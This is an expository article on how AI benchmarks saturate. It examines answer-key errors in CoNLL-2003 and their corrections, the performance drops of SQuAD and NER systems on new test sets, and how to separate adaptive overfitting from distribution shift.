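Older benchmarks were slightly more likely to be saturated. The share rose from 42.9% of those released in the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant. The paper nevertheless describes age as one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, based on a regression that considers all the properties together. That regression fits the 60 benchmarks closely (R² = 0.88), but it was built from those same benchmarks. With so many properties and so few benchmarks, a close fit would not be surprising even if the model predicted new benchmarks badly.

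Larger test sets tended to have lower index values, partly because of the formula. If the scores stay at 95% and 94%, the index is 0.98 on a 500-question test, 0.91 on a 10,000-question test and 0.38 on a million-question test. The result does not show that doubling the size of a test would widen the gap between its top systems. It does fit calculations by Card and colleagues in which larger tests detect smaller differences, which is a sound reason to build them.

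Researchers often keep test answers secret to stop them leaking into training data. In a February 2026 preprint, Akhtar and colleagues found no measurable difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, and they rejected the idea that secrecy delays it. Their evidence is weak because only eight of the benchmarks were private. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, the saturation rates of the two groups would have to differ by some 37 percentage points before the difference became statistically significant. Secrecy could therefore delay saturation considerably without the effect showing up in this sample.

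The comparison of answer formats is more reliable. It covers 28 benchmarks where systems choose from given answers and 31 where they write their own. The two groups were of similar age and showed no meaningful difference, but even this comparison would probably have missed a difference of less than about 25 points.

Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by crowdworkers, but the crowdsourced ones were also significantly older. Akhtar and colleagues say that the expert-written benchmarks had lower indices at comparable ages, though age may still explain part of the difference. Some expert-written benchmarks are saturated too. The paper lists MATH-500 as expert-written, and its index is 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts, the paper reports that the first system scored 87.7% and the fifth 82.9%. The formula gives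 an index of about 0.80 for these scores, which also counts as saturated.

Benchmarks with documented problems were saturated more often, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9 months for the others. Researchers have had more time to find faults in older benchmarks, and developers have had more time to improve their scores on them.

All of these comparisons depend on up-to-date leaderboards. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of several recent leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer report scores on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It explains that several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, but adds that developers may also omit scores because of cost or strategy. Once developers stop reporting scores,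 the leaderboard and any index computed from it stop being updated.

### Earlier and looser measures

Before Akhtar and colleagues, researchers mostly judged saturation by the shape of the record over time. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a public archive of benchmark scores. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. The researchers kept the record curves that had at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. They then used a clustering program to group the curves by shape:

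| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a long halt | 378 | 35% |
| Long halt, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The archive covers over sixty times as many benchmarks as the 2026 study, but the measure is cruder. Ott and colleagues rescaled each curve by its own lowest and highest scores, so a benchmark that stopped at 60% looks the same as one that stopped at 99%. They also had no statistical test for whether the leading systems differed. They name three possible causes for a halt, which the curve alone cannot distinguish: the technology stopped improving, researchers lost interest, or the benchmark reached its ceiling.

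The third group helps show how often a halt is temporary. In 241 of the 619 curves with a long halt, or about two in five, the record stood nearly still and then jumped, and some of the other 378 may have jumped since. Anyone who had retired these 241 benchmarks when progress stopped would have missed the jump. However, Ott and colleagues estimated that the archive held only about a third of all record results. They based this on a sample of 365 papers, of which only 14 reported a record, so the true share could easily be a fifth or a half. Missing records would make a curve look flatter than it was.

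Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) used "saturation" more loosely, for benchmarks whose best score had barely risen in a year. One example was the image-recognition test ImageNet, where the record rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022, from about 91%.

A stricter criterion for saturation can also give a much lower count than 29 in 60. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on dozens of benchmarks and excluded only four because the best model scored less than 0.05 above the median one. Their models ranged from very small to very large, so the best and median scores would be that close only on a very easy benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues compared only the top five models, and a benchmark that separates the best model from the median may still fail to separate those five. Their check is more useful for choosing among the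 best systems, while the comparison with the median is more useful for choosing among all of them.

### When saturation is good news

When a test covers a skill properly and every leading system gets nearly everything right, the systems have learned the skill. Akhtar and colleagues describe this kind of saturation as real progress. Someone who needs a program to read postcodes doesn't care that the five best programs are indistinguishable, as long as all are reliable.

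Saturation is a problem when a test can no longer show differences that still exist. This may happen because chance variation is larger than the real differences, or because the questions cover too little of the skill. Bowman and Dahl thought language benchmarks had reached this point by 2021. They considered the SuperGLUE tasks effectively saturated, yet experts could easily write simple examples on which top-scoring systems failed badly. The systems could still improve a great deal, but these benchmarks were unlikely to measure that improvement.

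Near-perfect scores can be difficult to interpret, as MATH-500 shows. When its parent dataset came out in 2021, the best model in the paper that introduced it scored 6.9%. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 99.2% on MATH-500, missing four questions. Systems have clearly become much better at this kind of mathematics. But Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem with the dataset. Some of its questions or answers may have been in the models' training data, so the last few points are weaker evidence of progress than they seem.

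Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation worst when a benchmark has known faults, because it creates false confidence that a question about a system's abilities is settled. They see a particular risk in regulation, where lists of approved tests often cannot change as fast as the tests become outdated. A sensible first step with any benchmark near its ceiling is to read the questions that the best systems still get wrong and check whether the system or the answer key is wrong.

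## Errors in the answer key: the CoNLL-2003 case

Researchers have checked the answer key for the English test part of CoNLL-2003 several times. In *CLEANCONLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) examined a sample of answers from one of the best systems that had been scored as errors. In 47% of them, the system was right and the key was wrong. By then, researchers had been using this key to compare systems for twenty years.

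### A problem that seemed solved

The belief that computers could find names reliably predates CoNLL-2003. In the 1990s, the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) held competitions in which programs marked the names in English news stories. The better systems at MUC-6 had F1 scores in the mid-90s, and the best reached 96. At MUC-7 the best entry scored 93.39 and a human annotator 97.60, according to ACL Wiki's *MUC-7 (State of the art)*. By 2007 companies were selling such programs, usually called taggers, and many people regarded the problem as solved.

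Vilain, Su and Lubar (2007) tested the view in their title, *Entity Extraction is a Boring Solved Problem*, on five taggers. Two were rule-based systems hand-built by experts, two were statistical systems trained on the MUC-6 data, and the fifth was their own. They ran all five on ten current-affairs stories that resembled the MUC data, forty business stories from the web, and the 2003 annual reports of eight large American companies.

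| Text | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current-affairs stories | 68.5 | 94.3 |
| Business stories | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| Company reports | 36.4 | 74.5 |

Two of the taggers did about as well on the current-affairs stories as the better MUC systems had, so the programs themselves were sound. On the company reports, the highest score overstates how well taggers generally did, because it came from the researchers' own tagger, which they had earlier adjusted to such reports. The next best scored 61.1. The scoring program also gave partial credit for a name with the right type but the wrong boundaries, while CoNLL-2003 counts only exact matches.

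The causes were details that a human reader would hardly notice. A newspaper shortens "3M Corporation" to "3M", but an annual report shortens it to "the Corporation", and most of the taggers missed many names of the second kind. Business websites often leave out "Inc.", and its absence contributed to 81% of the cases where the researchers' own tagger missed an organisation name. Organisations are harder to tag than people or places, and they made up 70% of the names in the reports but only 29% in the MUC-like stories. Vilain and colleagues suggested that the carefully edited news used in most NER research might be unusually easy to tag.

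### From 88.76 to 94.60

CoNLL-2003 also consists of carefully edited news. Its training and development stories date from late August 1996, and its test stories from December 1996. Annotators at the University of Antwerp labelled the names by hand, mostly following the MUC rules but adding a miscellaneous type.

The winner of the 2003 competition combined four systems and scored an F1 of 88.76 on the English data. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder estimated that its 0.45-point lead over the runner-up was within the range of chance. When they let five of the entries vote on each word, the F1 rose to 90.30. A similar vote on the competition's German data reached only 74.17.

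*Named Entity Recognition* (Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues, 2019) collects the scores that developers reported for later English taggers. The table shows a selection of these, plus the best score known to Liu and Ritter when they wrote *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022).

| Year | Tagger | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Competition winner | 88.76 |
| 2011 | Early neural network | 89.59 |
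| 2016 | Neural network that also reads the letters of each word | 91.21 |
| 2018 | ELMo, which adds a language model | 92.22 |
| 2018 | Flair, whose language model works letter by letter | 93.09 |
| 2019 | Fine-tuned language model | 93.5 |
| 2021 | ACE, which combines several language models | 94.60 |

The winning system in 2003 missed or mislabelled roughly 630 of the 5,648 names in the test set, and ACE roughly 300. Most of the progress after 2016 came from language models, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text before they see any labelled names.

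Not all of these figures are easy to reproduce. Stanislawek and colleagues ran BERT, a language model from Google, and got 91.62, where its developers had reported 92.4. In *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020) tried to rerun the top ten taggers on a public leaderboard and succeeded with three. By then, the 0.8-point difference between the two BERT runs was as large as many of the improvements being published.

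### What a wrong label does to the score

Because a tagger loses points wherever it is right and the key is wrong, even a flawless one scores below 100.

The test part contains the headline "SOCCER - JAPAN GET LUCKY WIN, CHINA IN SURPRISE DEFEAT". The original key has JAPAN as a location and CHINA as a person. Under the annotation rules a country's name is a location even when it stands for the national team, so both names should be locations. Two later corrections repaired the label in different ways. The table shows the three keys, with the F1 on this headline for a tagger that calls both names locations and for one that calls both organisations:

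| Answer key | JAPAN | CHINA | F1 for two locations | F1 for two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2003 | LOC | PER | 50 | 0 |
| Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019), in *CrossWeigh* | LOC | LOC | 100 | 0 |
| CleanCoNLL, by Rücker and Akbik | ORG | ORG | 0 | 100 |

The first tagger follows the rules perfectly but scores half marks against the original key. The second reads the headline sensibly, since both names refer to football teams, but scores zero until the rules change.

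Other labels are plainly wrong. Reiss and colleagues found "Wednesday" and the city of Antwerp labelled as organisations, and Rücker and Akbik found "Green" labelled as a person in "Green and black face paint". Elsewhere, the sentence-splitting software cut a name in two, leaving "Results of National Basketball" and "Association games on Friday" as separate sentences, so a tagger that works sentence by sentence cannot recover the full name.

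Liu and Ritter measured how closely a careful person would agree with the answer key. While labelling a new test set of 2020 news, they mixed in some of the old test articles to check how well they were following the original style. Their labels for the old articles scored 95.46 against the original key. The best tagger scored 94.60, only 0.86 points lower, or about 50 names across the whole test set.

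The score of 95.46 is a useful guide to where the benchmark stops measuring progress, but it isn't a strict maximum. Some of the missing 4.5 points come from the relabellers' mistakes and from ambiguous names. When the two authors labelled the same articles, one scored 96.23 against the other, so people disagree a good deal even after agreeing on the rules.

A tagger could also pass 95.46 without being better than a person at finding names. Like the systems trained on SQuAD, it learns the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the annotators marked only "Tel Aviv" as the second team in the training sentence "Hapoel Haifa 3 Maccabi Tel Aviv 1", but correctly marked "Maccabi Tel Aviv" in the test sentence "Hapoel Jerusalem 0 Maccabi Tel Aviv 4". Wang and colleagues trained Flair five times, and it got the team's name wrong in the test sentence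 every time. When they gave suspicious training sentences less weight, it got the name right all five times. Flair lost points for the learned mistake because the test label was correct, but a tagger gains points by repeating a mistake that is in both the training and test data.

### Searching for the errors

Rereading the whole key is slow, so each group of researchers narrowed the search in its own way. Stanislawek and colleagues examined 1,101 names that at least one of five well-known taggers had got wrong, and changed a label only when every member of the team was sure. Reiss and colleagues later counted 99 label errors in the Stanislawek team's findings. This method can find an error only where at least one of the chosen taggers disagreed with the key. The team also left out the miscellaneous type, which it thought too vague to judge.

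Wang and colleagues hired five annotators to read the entire test set. Two of them checked each sentence, using search engines, and a final round settled any disagreements between them or with the original labels. They corrected 186 of the 3,453 sentences, or 5.4%.

Reiss and colleagues found the problem by accident. While looking for names that all the 2003 systems had missed but modern ones could find, they noticed that about a third of those they examined were wrong in the answer key. To find more errors, they trained groups of 17 deliberately weak taggers and looked for places where most of a group agreed on a label that was not in the key. Strong taggers would have been less useful because they agree with the key too often, including where it is wrong. This procedure flagged 3,182 of the 35,089 labels in the whole dataset. The team read these and found 850 errors, plus another 470 nearby.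 Of these 1,320 errors, 421 were in the test set, equal to 7.5% of its 5,648 names.

Rücker and Akbik started from the version by Reiss and colleagues and linked the names to Wikipedia, using an existing set of links that covered about four-fifths of them. In a story about betting odds, for instance, the original key labels the bookmaker William Hill as a person, but the link leads to an article about a company, so the label should be organization. They also trained taggers on most of the data, ran them on sentences with names the taggers had never seen, and reviewed each disagreement by hand. They changed 7.0% of the labels in the whole dataset and 9.4% in the test set.

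Later searches found more errors, partly because each team looked harder than the last and partly because the later teams defined errors more broadly.

### Why the corrected versions disagree

Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, compared the versions that existed when they began and made a new one for the test part. Each row below is one corrected version:

| Version | Parts corrected | Changes to the test part | Broken sentences and words | A country's name for its team |
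|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Test only | 309 word labels | Left alone | Location |
| Reiss and colleagues | All | 565 word labels | Some repaired | Usually organisation |
| CleanCoNLL | All | 9.4% of names | Some repaired | Organisation |
| CoNLL# | Test only | 457 word labels | Repaired wherever found | Location |

The last column accounts for much of the disagreement. Rueda and colleagues thought a correction should bring the labels into line with the original rules, because most new taggers are still trained on the original training set. If the test set followed other rules, a tagger would lose points for doing what it was trained to do. Rücker and Akbik thought the rules themselves were inconsistent, because a football club referred to by its city's name is labelled an organisation, while a national team referred to by its country's name is labelled a location. They changed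 this throughout the dataset, so that taggers could be trained on the new rule as well as tested on it.

In more than a hundred sports fixtures such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE", with a single exception, the annotators labelled the visiting team as an organisation and the home team as a location. Wang and colleagues left these labels alone because they were consistent. According to Rücker and Akbik, Reiss and colleagues changed some of the home teams to organisations but missed others, so their correction introduced an inconsistency.

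Some labelling choices have no right answer. CleanCoNLL labels every airport as an organisation, including "Atlanta" in "the flight to Atlanta", which many readers would call a place. "Florida Supreme Court" could be labelled as one name or two. In the first round of review, Rücker and Akbik agreed on the label for only 79.3% of the doubtful names, and they refined their rules afterwards.

Rueda and colleagues also judged which label was right when two versions disagreed. The 2019 version by Wang and colleagues and ReCoNLL, a smaller correction from 2020, differed on 276 words. Rueda and colleagues chose the Wang label in 69% of these cases and the ReCoNLL label in 27%, and thought both wrong in the rest. When they compared their own labels with those of Reiss and colleagues, they adopted the Reiss label in only about 5% of the disagreements. A single graduate student made these judgments,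 so the percentages reflect one person's reading of the original rules. They are a fair measure of how far the versions differ, but weaker evidence of which is best.

A researcher testing a tagger trained on the original training data should probably use CoNLL# or the version by Wang and colleagues. CleanCoNLL suits someone who can retrain the tagger. Scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable, even when both use the same articles.

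### What correction does to the scores

The first corrections moved scores in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues' key raised the scores of six taggers by 0.8 to 1.2 points each. Reiss and colleagues' key lowered the scores of all sixteen entries from 2003 and of three modern taggers trained on the original training data. The modern taggers gained only when the researchers retrained them on corrected data, and the best of them then rose from 93.22 to 94.04. The difference makes sense if the taggers had learned the annotators' habits, because they would then score higher when slips were fixed and lower when the habits themselves were changed.

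By a rough calculation, a tagger that gave the corrected answer for every name in the test set would score about 92.5 on the original key. This assumes that all 421 errors Reiss and colleagues found were wrong types or boundaries, so that the tagger would agree with the key on 5,227 of 5,648 names. Some of the errors are names that the key leaves out or wrongly includes, which lower the score half as much, so the true figure might be a point higher. The best tagger scored 94.60 on that key. The leading taggers were therefore probably scoring higher on the original test than a flawless one would have, which is possible only if they reproduced some of the key's errors and odd rules.

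Three pairs of 2003 entries swapped places in Reiss and colleagues' corrected results, although they wrote that the ranking did not change. The entries in each pair had been less than 0.4 points apart, which is within the range of chance for that test. The larger differences survived the corrections, but on a benchmark near its ceiling, only small differences remain between the leading systems.

CleanCoNLL gives a clearer picture. Rücker and Akbik trained and tested four taggers on the different versions:

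| Tagger | Original key | Wang and colleagues | Reiss and colleagues | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 92.77 | 93.75 | 92.92 | 94.21 |
| ACE, one sentence at a time | 93.56 | 94.77 | 93.48 | 95.89 |
| Biaffine | 93.84 | 95.00 | 94.34 | 97.08 |
| FLERT | 93.94 | 95.28 | 94.32 | 96.98 |

The top score rose to 97.1. The spread among the four taggers also widened, from 1.2 points on the original key to 2.9 on CleanCoNLL. Flair, the oldest, gained 1.4 points, while the two taggers built on a large, more recent language model gained about three. Wrong labels had obscured part of the difference between the taggers. Correcting the key separated them again without any new test articles, although the change in training data may account for some of the effect.

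The researchers then took 100 of FLERT's errors on each version and judged whether the tagger or the key was at fault. The tagger was right in 47 of the 100 cases on the original key, 31 on the version by Reiss and colleagues, and 6 on CleanCoNLL. With samples of 100, the first figure could be off by ten points either way, but a fall from 47 to 6 is far too large to be due to chance. A more serious weakness is that the two judges had made CleanCoNLL themselves, as they acknowledge, and would tend to agree with their own labels.

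Their figures are consistent, though. FLERT fell 6.1 points short of a perfect score on the original key. If errors in the key caused 47% of that shortfall, the tagger's real errors came to about 3.2 points. On CleanCoNLL it fell 3.0 points short, and 94% of that was either tagger error or open to dispute, which comes to 2.8 points. Both calculations give the tagger a corrected score of about 97, so errors in the original key had nearly doubled its apparent error rate.

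Rücker and Akbik conclude that taggers can still improve on this kind of text and that CleanCoNLL can measure the improvement. But taggers already reach an F1 score of 97.1 on CleanCoNLL, which leaves little to measure on news from 1996.

### What one average hides

Rueda and colleagues sorted the 231 test articles by subject. There were 101 on sport, 67 on the economy and 63 on world events. They then scored three leading taggers on each group, first with the original key and then with CoNLL#. These are the results for the best of the three, LUKE, a tagger that represents whole names as well as single words:

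| Articles | Original key | CoNLL# |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 95.93 | 98.29 |
| World events | 94.72 | 97.54 |
| Economy | 89.22 | 92.67 |
| All | 94.44 | 97.10 |

Even on the corrected key, LUKE did worst on the economy stories. It made 148 errors on them, compared with 123 on sport and 67 on world events, although they make up less than a third of the articles. The average of 97.10 barely reflects this because it is calculated over names, and sports articles contain many of them. Fifty-nine of the articles contain only tables of fixtures and results.

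The economy articles also include tables, such as stock and commodity prices, and these are the hardest part of the test. On these 14 articles, LUKE scored 76.66 even with the corrected key, and the other two taggers scored 78.38 and 81.91. Correcting the key raised two of the three taggers' scores on these articles and lowered the third's, so label errors do not explain the low scores. With so few articles, each figure is rough.

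The taggers made errors on abbreviations such as NYMEX, the New York commodities exchange, and on a ship named Algoa Day. In a line about hog prices, all three took "Manitoba" for the Canadian province, when it was short for Manitoba Pork, an organisation mentioned earlier in the article. The taggers of 2007 had similar trouble with shortened company names. Someone who needs to tag market reports would learn more from the economy row than from the average.

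The average also combines results for names that appear in the training data and names that do not. On CoNLL#, LUKE found 99.2% of the first group and 94.6% of the second. Nearly all the remaining room for improvement on this benchmark is in unfamiliar names, so a test with fewer names repeated from the training data would leave models more room to improve.

### Scores since the corrections

Researchers still use the original answer key, although corrected versions exist. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open language models, small by current standards at 3 to 9 billion parameters, to write out each sentence with brackets around the names. On the original key, the models scored between 93.15 and 93.85, about the level taggers had reached in 2019.

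The required answer format affected scores more than the choice of model did. When Zhan and colleagues asked models to give each name's position as a character count, the average score fell from 93.59 to 61.62. It rose back to 92.41 when the positions were ignored, because the models had found the names but miscounted the characters.

Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Zhan and colleagues list "Super 12" as a typical case of a model marking a name where there is none. The sentence is about playing for New South Wales "in the Super 12 next year", and the Super 12 was a rugby competition. The original rules put sporting events such as the 1000 Lakes Rally in the miscellaneous class, so the model's answer looks right. In the largest group of errors, 38%, the model gave a name the wrong type. The researchers attribute these errors to a conflict between the model's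 knowledge of the world and the dataset's particular rules. A more knowledgeable model would not necessarily do better on such a test, and scores near 94 are weak evidence of how well today's strongest models find names.

Newer NER datasets have mostly moved away from English news. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 30 datasets in 22 languages, built by volunteers. It labels only people, places and organisations, dropping the miscellaneous class that caused so much trouble in CoNLL-2003. The team gave three language models the same written instructions as the human annotators, without any training on examples. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged an F1 of 50, compared with 74 for agreement between human annotators. All three models were cheaper or older than the current best.

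These datasets leave far more room for improvement than CoNLL-2003, but less than the full distance from 50 to 100. The agreement of 74 is a sign that the labels are unsettled. Annotators agreed well on people but much less on organisations, where agreement in the Korean dataset was only 44, partly because the same words can name both a place and an institution, as with "the White House". Some of these measurements cover as little as 5% of the documents. If these measurements are typical, label noise will become a problem in the new datasets well before systems score in the nineties.

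### Corrected keys for reading comprehension

Reading-comprehension datasets also have errors in their answer keys. SQuAD 2.0, for example, marks some answerable questions as unanswerable. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from fifteen benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, to remove wrong answers and ambiguous wording. They called the results "platinum benchmarks", a step up from the "gold" labels of an ordinary answer key. On the cleaned questions, leading language models of the time still failed at some simple tasks, including primary-school word problems. As with CleanCoNLL, correcting the answer key made the systems' remaining errors easier to see.

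Vendrow and colleagues read by hand only the questions on which a model disagreed with the key. This saves a great deal of reading but misses an error when every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Reiss and colleagues chose weak taggers to reduce that risk. The risk is harder to avoid with models that may have seen a benchmark's answers during training.

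## Repeated use of the same test set

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still give inflated scores if researchers keep using its test results to decide what to build next. By 2020, teams had been competing on the SQuAD leaderboard for almost four years, and NER researchers had been reporting results on the same 231 news articles since 2003. If some of the methods researchers kept just happened to suit those questions and articles, some of the measured gains would disappear on new ones.

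Choosing the luckiest of many systems adds a few points at most, but someone who uses the scores as feedback can gain far more. Suppose a person submits a hundred sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half the sets will score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. The person reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all hundred now score slightly above it, and then answers each question by majority vote. The vote gets about 60% of this test right, although it would get only 50% on any other test. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015. Researchers rarely do this on purpose, but they do something milder whenever they keep the design choices that raised a test score and drop the rest.

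### Three parts of a drop in score

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for SQuAD to find out how much of its progress would survive. They used a formula from an earlier study of image recognition, which splits the difference between a system's old and new scores into three parts. They state it in terms of errors, but it works the same way for scores:

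old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

Here A is the score the system would get on an unlimited supply of the old kind of question, and B is the corresponding score for the new kind.

| Part | Name | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| old score − A | Adaptivity gap | Researchers chose the system partly by its results on the old test |
| A − B | Distribution gap | The new questions are of a different kind |
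| B − new score | Generalization gap | The new test is only a sample, so luck plays a part |

Suppose a system scores 90 on the old test and 80 on a new one about product reviews. Let A be its expected score on fresh questions from the old test's distribution, and B its expected score on questions from the new test's distribution. If A is 89 and B is 80.5, the 10-point drop consists of an adaptivity gap of 1 point (90 − 89), a distribution gap of 8.5 (89 − 80.5) and a generalization gap of 0.5 (80.5 − 80). Researchers can't observe A or B directly, so to estimate the adaptivity gap they have to design the new test to keep the other two gaps small.

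The generalization gap is easy to limit. The system's builders never saw the new questions, so ordinary statistics apply, and a few thousand questions keep the gap to about half a point. To shrink the distribution gap, researchers write the new questions by the same procedure and about the same kind of text as the old ones. Any remaining drop is then mostly the adaptivity gap.

The old test questions may have been a little easier than average, which would raise every system's old score by a similar amount without any overfitting. Overfitting should affect later systems more, because their builders had more past results to learn from. It would therefore make a graph of new scores against old ones bend away from a straight line at the top.

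### New Wikipedia questions for SQuAD

Miller and colleagues closely followed Stanford's procedure for building SQuAD. From the same list of 10,000 articles, they excluded any already in SQuAD's training or development sets, drew 48, and used the text as it stood around June 2016. They also used Stanford's code, instructions and time limits, and matched its pay after adjusting for inflation. One small difference was that their workers wrote questions on at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. They collected 7,938 new questions.

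They then ran more than a hundred systems from the leaderboard on them. Because Stanford had required teams to submit their programs, the researchers could run each system exactly as its builders had left it. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves, after practising on 500 training questions. Here are some of the F1 scores, with those for Amazon reviews, another of the four new sets:

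| System | SQuAD test | New Wikipedia | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| AllenNLP's BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| The researchers | 95.1 (development questions) | 92.4 | 92.1 |

Scores on the new Wikipedia questions differed from the old scores by an average of 1.5 points, and 95% of the systems were within 2.7 points of their old scores. The new scores lay almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. The researchers found no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

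The line's slope was 0.92, though, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly less than a point on the new one. XLNet lost about two points more than AllenNLP's BiDAF, which is consistent with mild overfitting. But the new questions or their answer key may instead have lowered any very good reader's score by a couple of points. The researchers, whose own answers gave the human scores, had not adapted to the SQuAD test, yet they lost 2.7 points on the new questions, about as much as XLNet did. Each human score is based on only about 1,000 questions, so this comparison could be off by a point or more. Even if overfitting caused all of XLNet's extra loss, it would explain only about two of the 18 points that separate XLNet from BiDAF on the leaderboard.

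SQuAD's development set provided a second check. Its questions and answers are public, and teams consult them far more often than the secret test set. Scores on the two sets still matched closely for every system except three, which had trained directly on the development questions. Because the comparison can expose systems that have learned the answers, the close match for the others is more convincing evidence that they had not.

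Roelofs and colleagues had already found little or no adaptive overfitting in Kaggle competitions, and other researchers had found none when they rebuilt the test sets of well-known image-recognition benchmarks. Overfitting was more likely on SQuAD than in most Kaggle competitions because so many teams had worked on it for so long.

### Text from outside Wikipedia

The other three test sets measured the distribution gap. The researchers collected the questions in the same way, so the source of the text was the only intended difference.

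| New test set | Text | Average loss, systems | Loss, people | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 797 articles from 2015 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 1,969 posts from January 2016 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 1,909 reviews of home and kitchen products | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The losses on Reddit and Amazon text are around ten times the loss on new Wikipedia questions. People lost at most 3.0 points, so the new questions were not much harder for a careful reader. A system's SQuAD score would have badly overstated how well it could answer questions about customer reviews, because of the change in text rather than overfitting.

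It is unclear why the text mattered so much. The researchers checked whether the new sets had different types of answer, questions worded less like the passages, or questions that required different reasoning. Reddit and Amazon questions did more often require general knowledge to connect their wording to the passage (20.3% and 18.8%, against 8.3% for SQuAD). But adjusting for each of these differences explained little or none of the drops.

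The slopes above 1 mean that better systems lost fewer points. On Amazon reviews, AllenNLP's BiDAF lost 21 points and BERT-Large lost 12. Whether better systems handle unfamiliar text better depends on the measure, though, because BERT's shortfall from a perfect score grew proportionally more than BiDAF's. BiDAF's shortfall nearly doubled, from 22.8 to 43.8, while BERT's became more than two and a half times as large, rising from 7.3 to 19.2. The researchers' own shortfall grew by about 60%.

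A high SQuAD score also didn't guarantee that an individual system would do as well on other text. XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match on New York Times text, far more than other systems with similar SQuAD scores.

### CoNLL-2003 taggers on news from 2020

For NER, Liu and Ritter built the 2020 news test set from Reuters articles published between 5 and 7 December 2020, matching the dates of almost all the original test articles 24 years earlier. They split the text into words with the original software and chose articles at random until the new set was as long as the old one, about 46,600 words. They then labelled the names by hand themselves.

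Unlike Miller and colleagues, they could not rerun the systems that developers had submitted over the years. They trained more than 20 taggers on the original 1996 training data, most of them five times with different random starting points, and averaged the scores. They made sure that none of the language models behind the taggers had been trained on text from December 2020 or later.

| Tagger | Old test, F1 | 2020 news, F1 | Relative change |
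|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF (2016) | 91.00 | 72.57 | −20.25% |
| Stanford NLP (2005) | 88.28 | 76.58 | −13.25% |
| Flair (2018) | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.57% |
| BERT-Large (2019) | 91.77 | 89.93 | −2.01% |
| RoBERTa-Large (2019) | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.64% |
| LUKE (2020) | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.10% |

The changes are percentages of the old score, so BiLSTM-CRF lost 18.4 points. The older taggers did much worse on the new articles, while several recent ones did slightly better, even though their labelled examples were more than twenty years old. In a linear fit across all the taggers, each additional point on the old test corresponded to an average of 2.73 more points on the new one. The researchers concluded that the gains since 2003 had not come from overfitting and that the old test had understated them.

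The gains on new text are real, since they appear on articles that no developer had used. It is less certain that LUKE's score did not drop there. With the corrected labels of CoNLL#, LUKE scored about 97 on the old test, nearly two points above its score on the 2020 news, so mistakes in the old answer key may have hidden a small drop. The size of the drop is hard to judge because the new answer key surely contains some mistakes too, as its two annotators did not fully agree.

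### Separating overfitting from ageing text

The slope is weaker evidence about overfitting than about progress, because two effects push it in opposite directions. Overfitting would raise later taggers' scores on the old test set and so lower the slope. But later taggers also use language models trained on more recent text, which helps them with recent names and raises the slope. The slope of 2.73 shows that the second effect, along with other improvements, was larger than the first, but not whether overfitting was zero or a point or two.

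Flair and RoBERTa-Large differ by a quarter of a point on the old test and by six points on the new one, which shows how strong the other influences are. One point of overfitting would be undetectable beside a difference that large.

Liu and Ritter tested the effect of ageing directly by retraining the language models inside Flair and ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019. The original versions were trained on news from 2007 to 2011. Flair's relative loss on the 2020 articles fell from 5.6% to 2.7%, and ELMo's from 5.7% to 1.4%. The newer text helped both models, but it helped ELMo more. More than half of Flair's improvement came from a lower score on the old test, whereas ELMo gained almost four points on the new articles and lost only a quarter of a point on the old ones.

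Ageing cannot be the only cause. Google's T5 comes in several sizes, all trained on the same web text, and its relative change improved steadily with size, from −2.9% for the smallest version to +0.7% for the largest. The year of the training data made less difference. When the researchers continued training RoBERTa's smallest version on news from a single year, scores on the 2020 articles ranged only from 92.7 to 93.3 depending on the year, with some tendency for later years to give higher scores.

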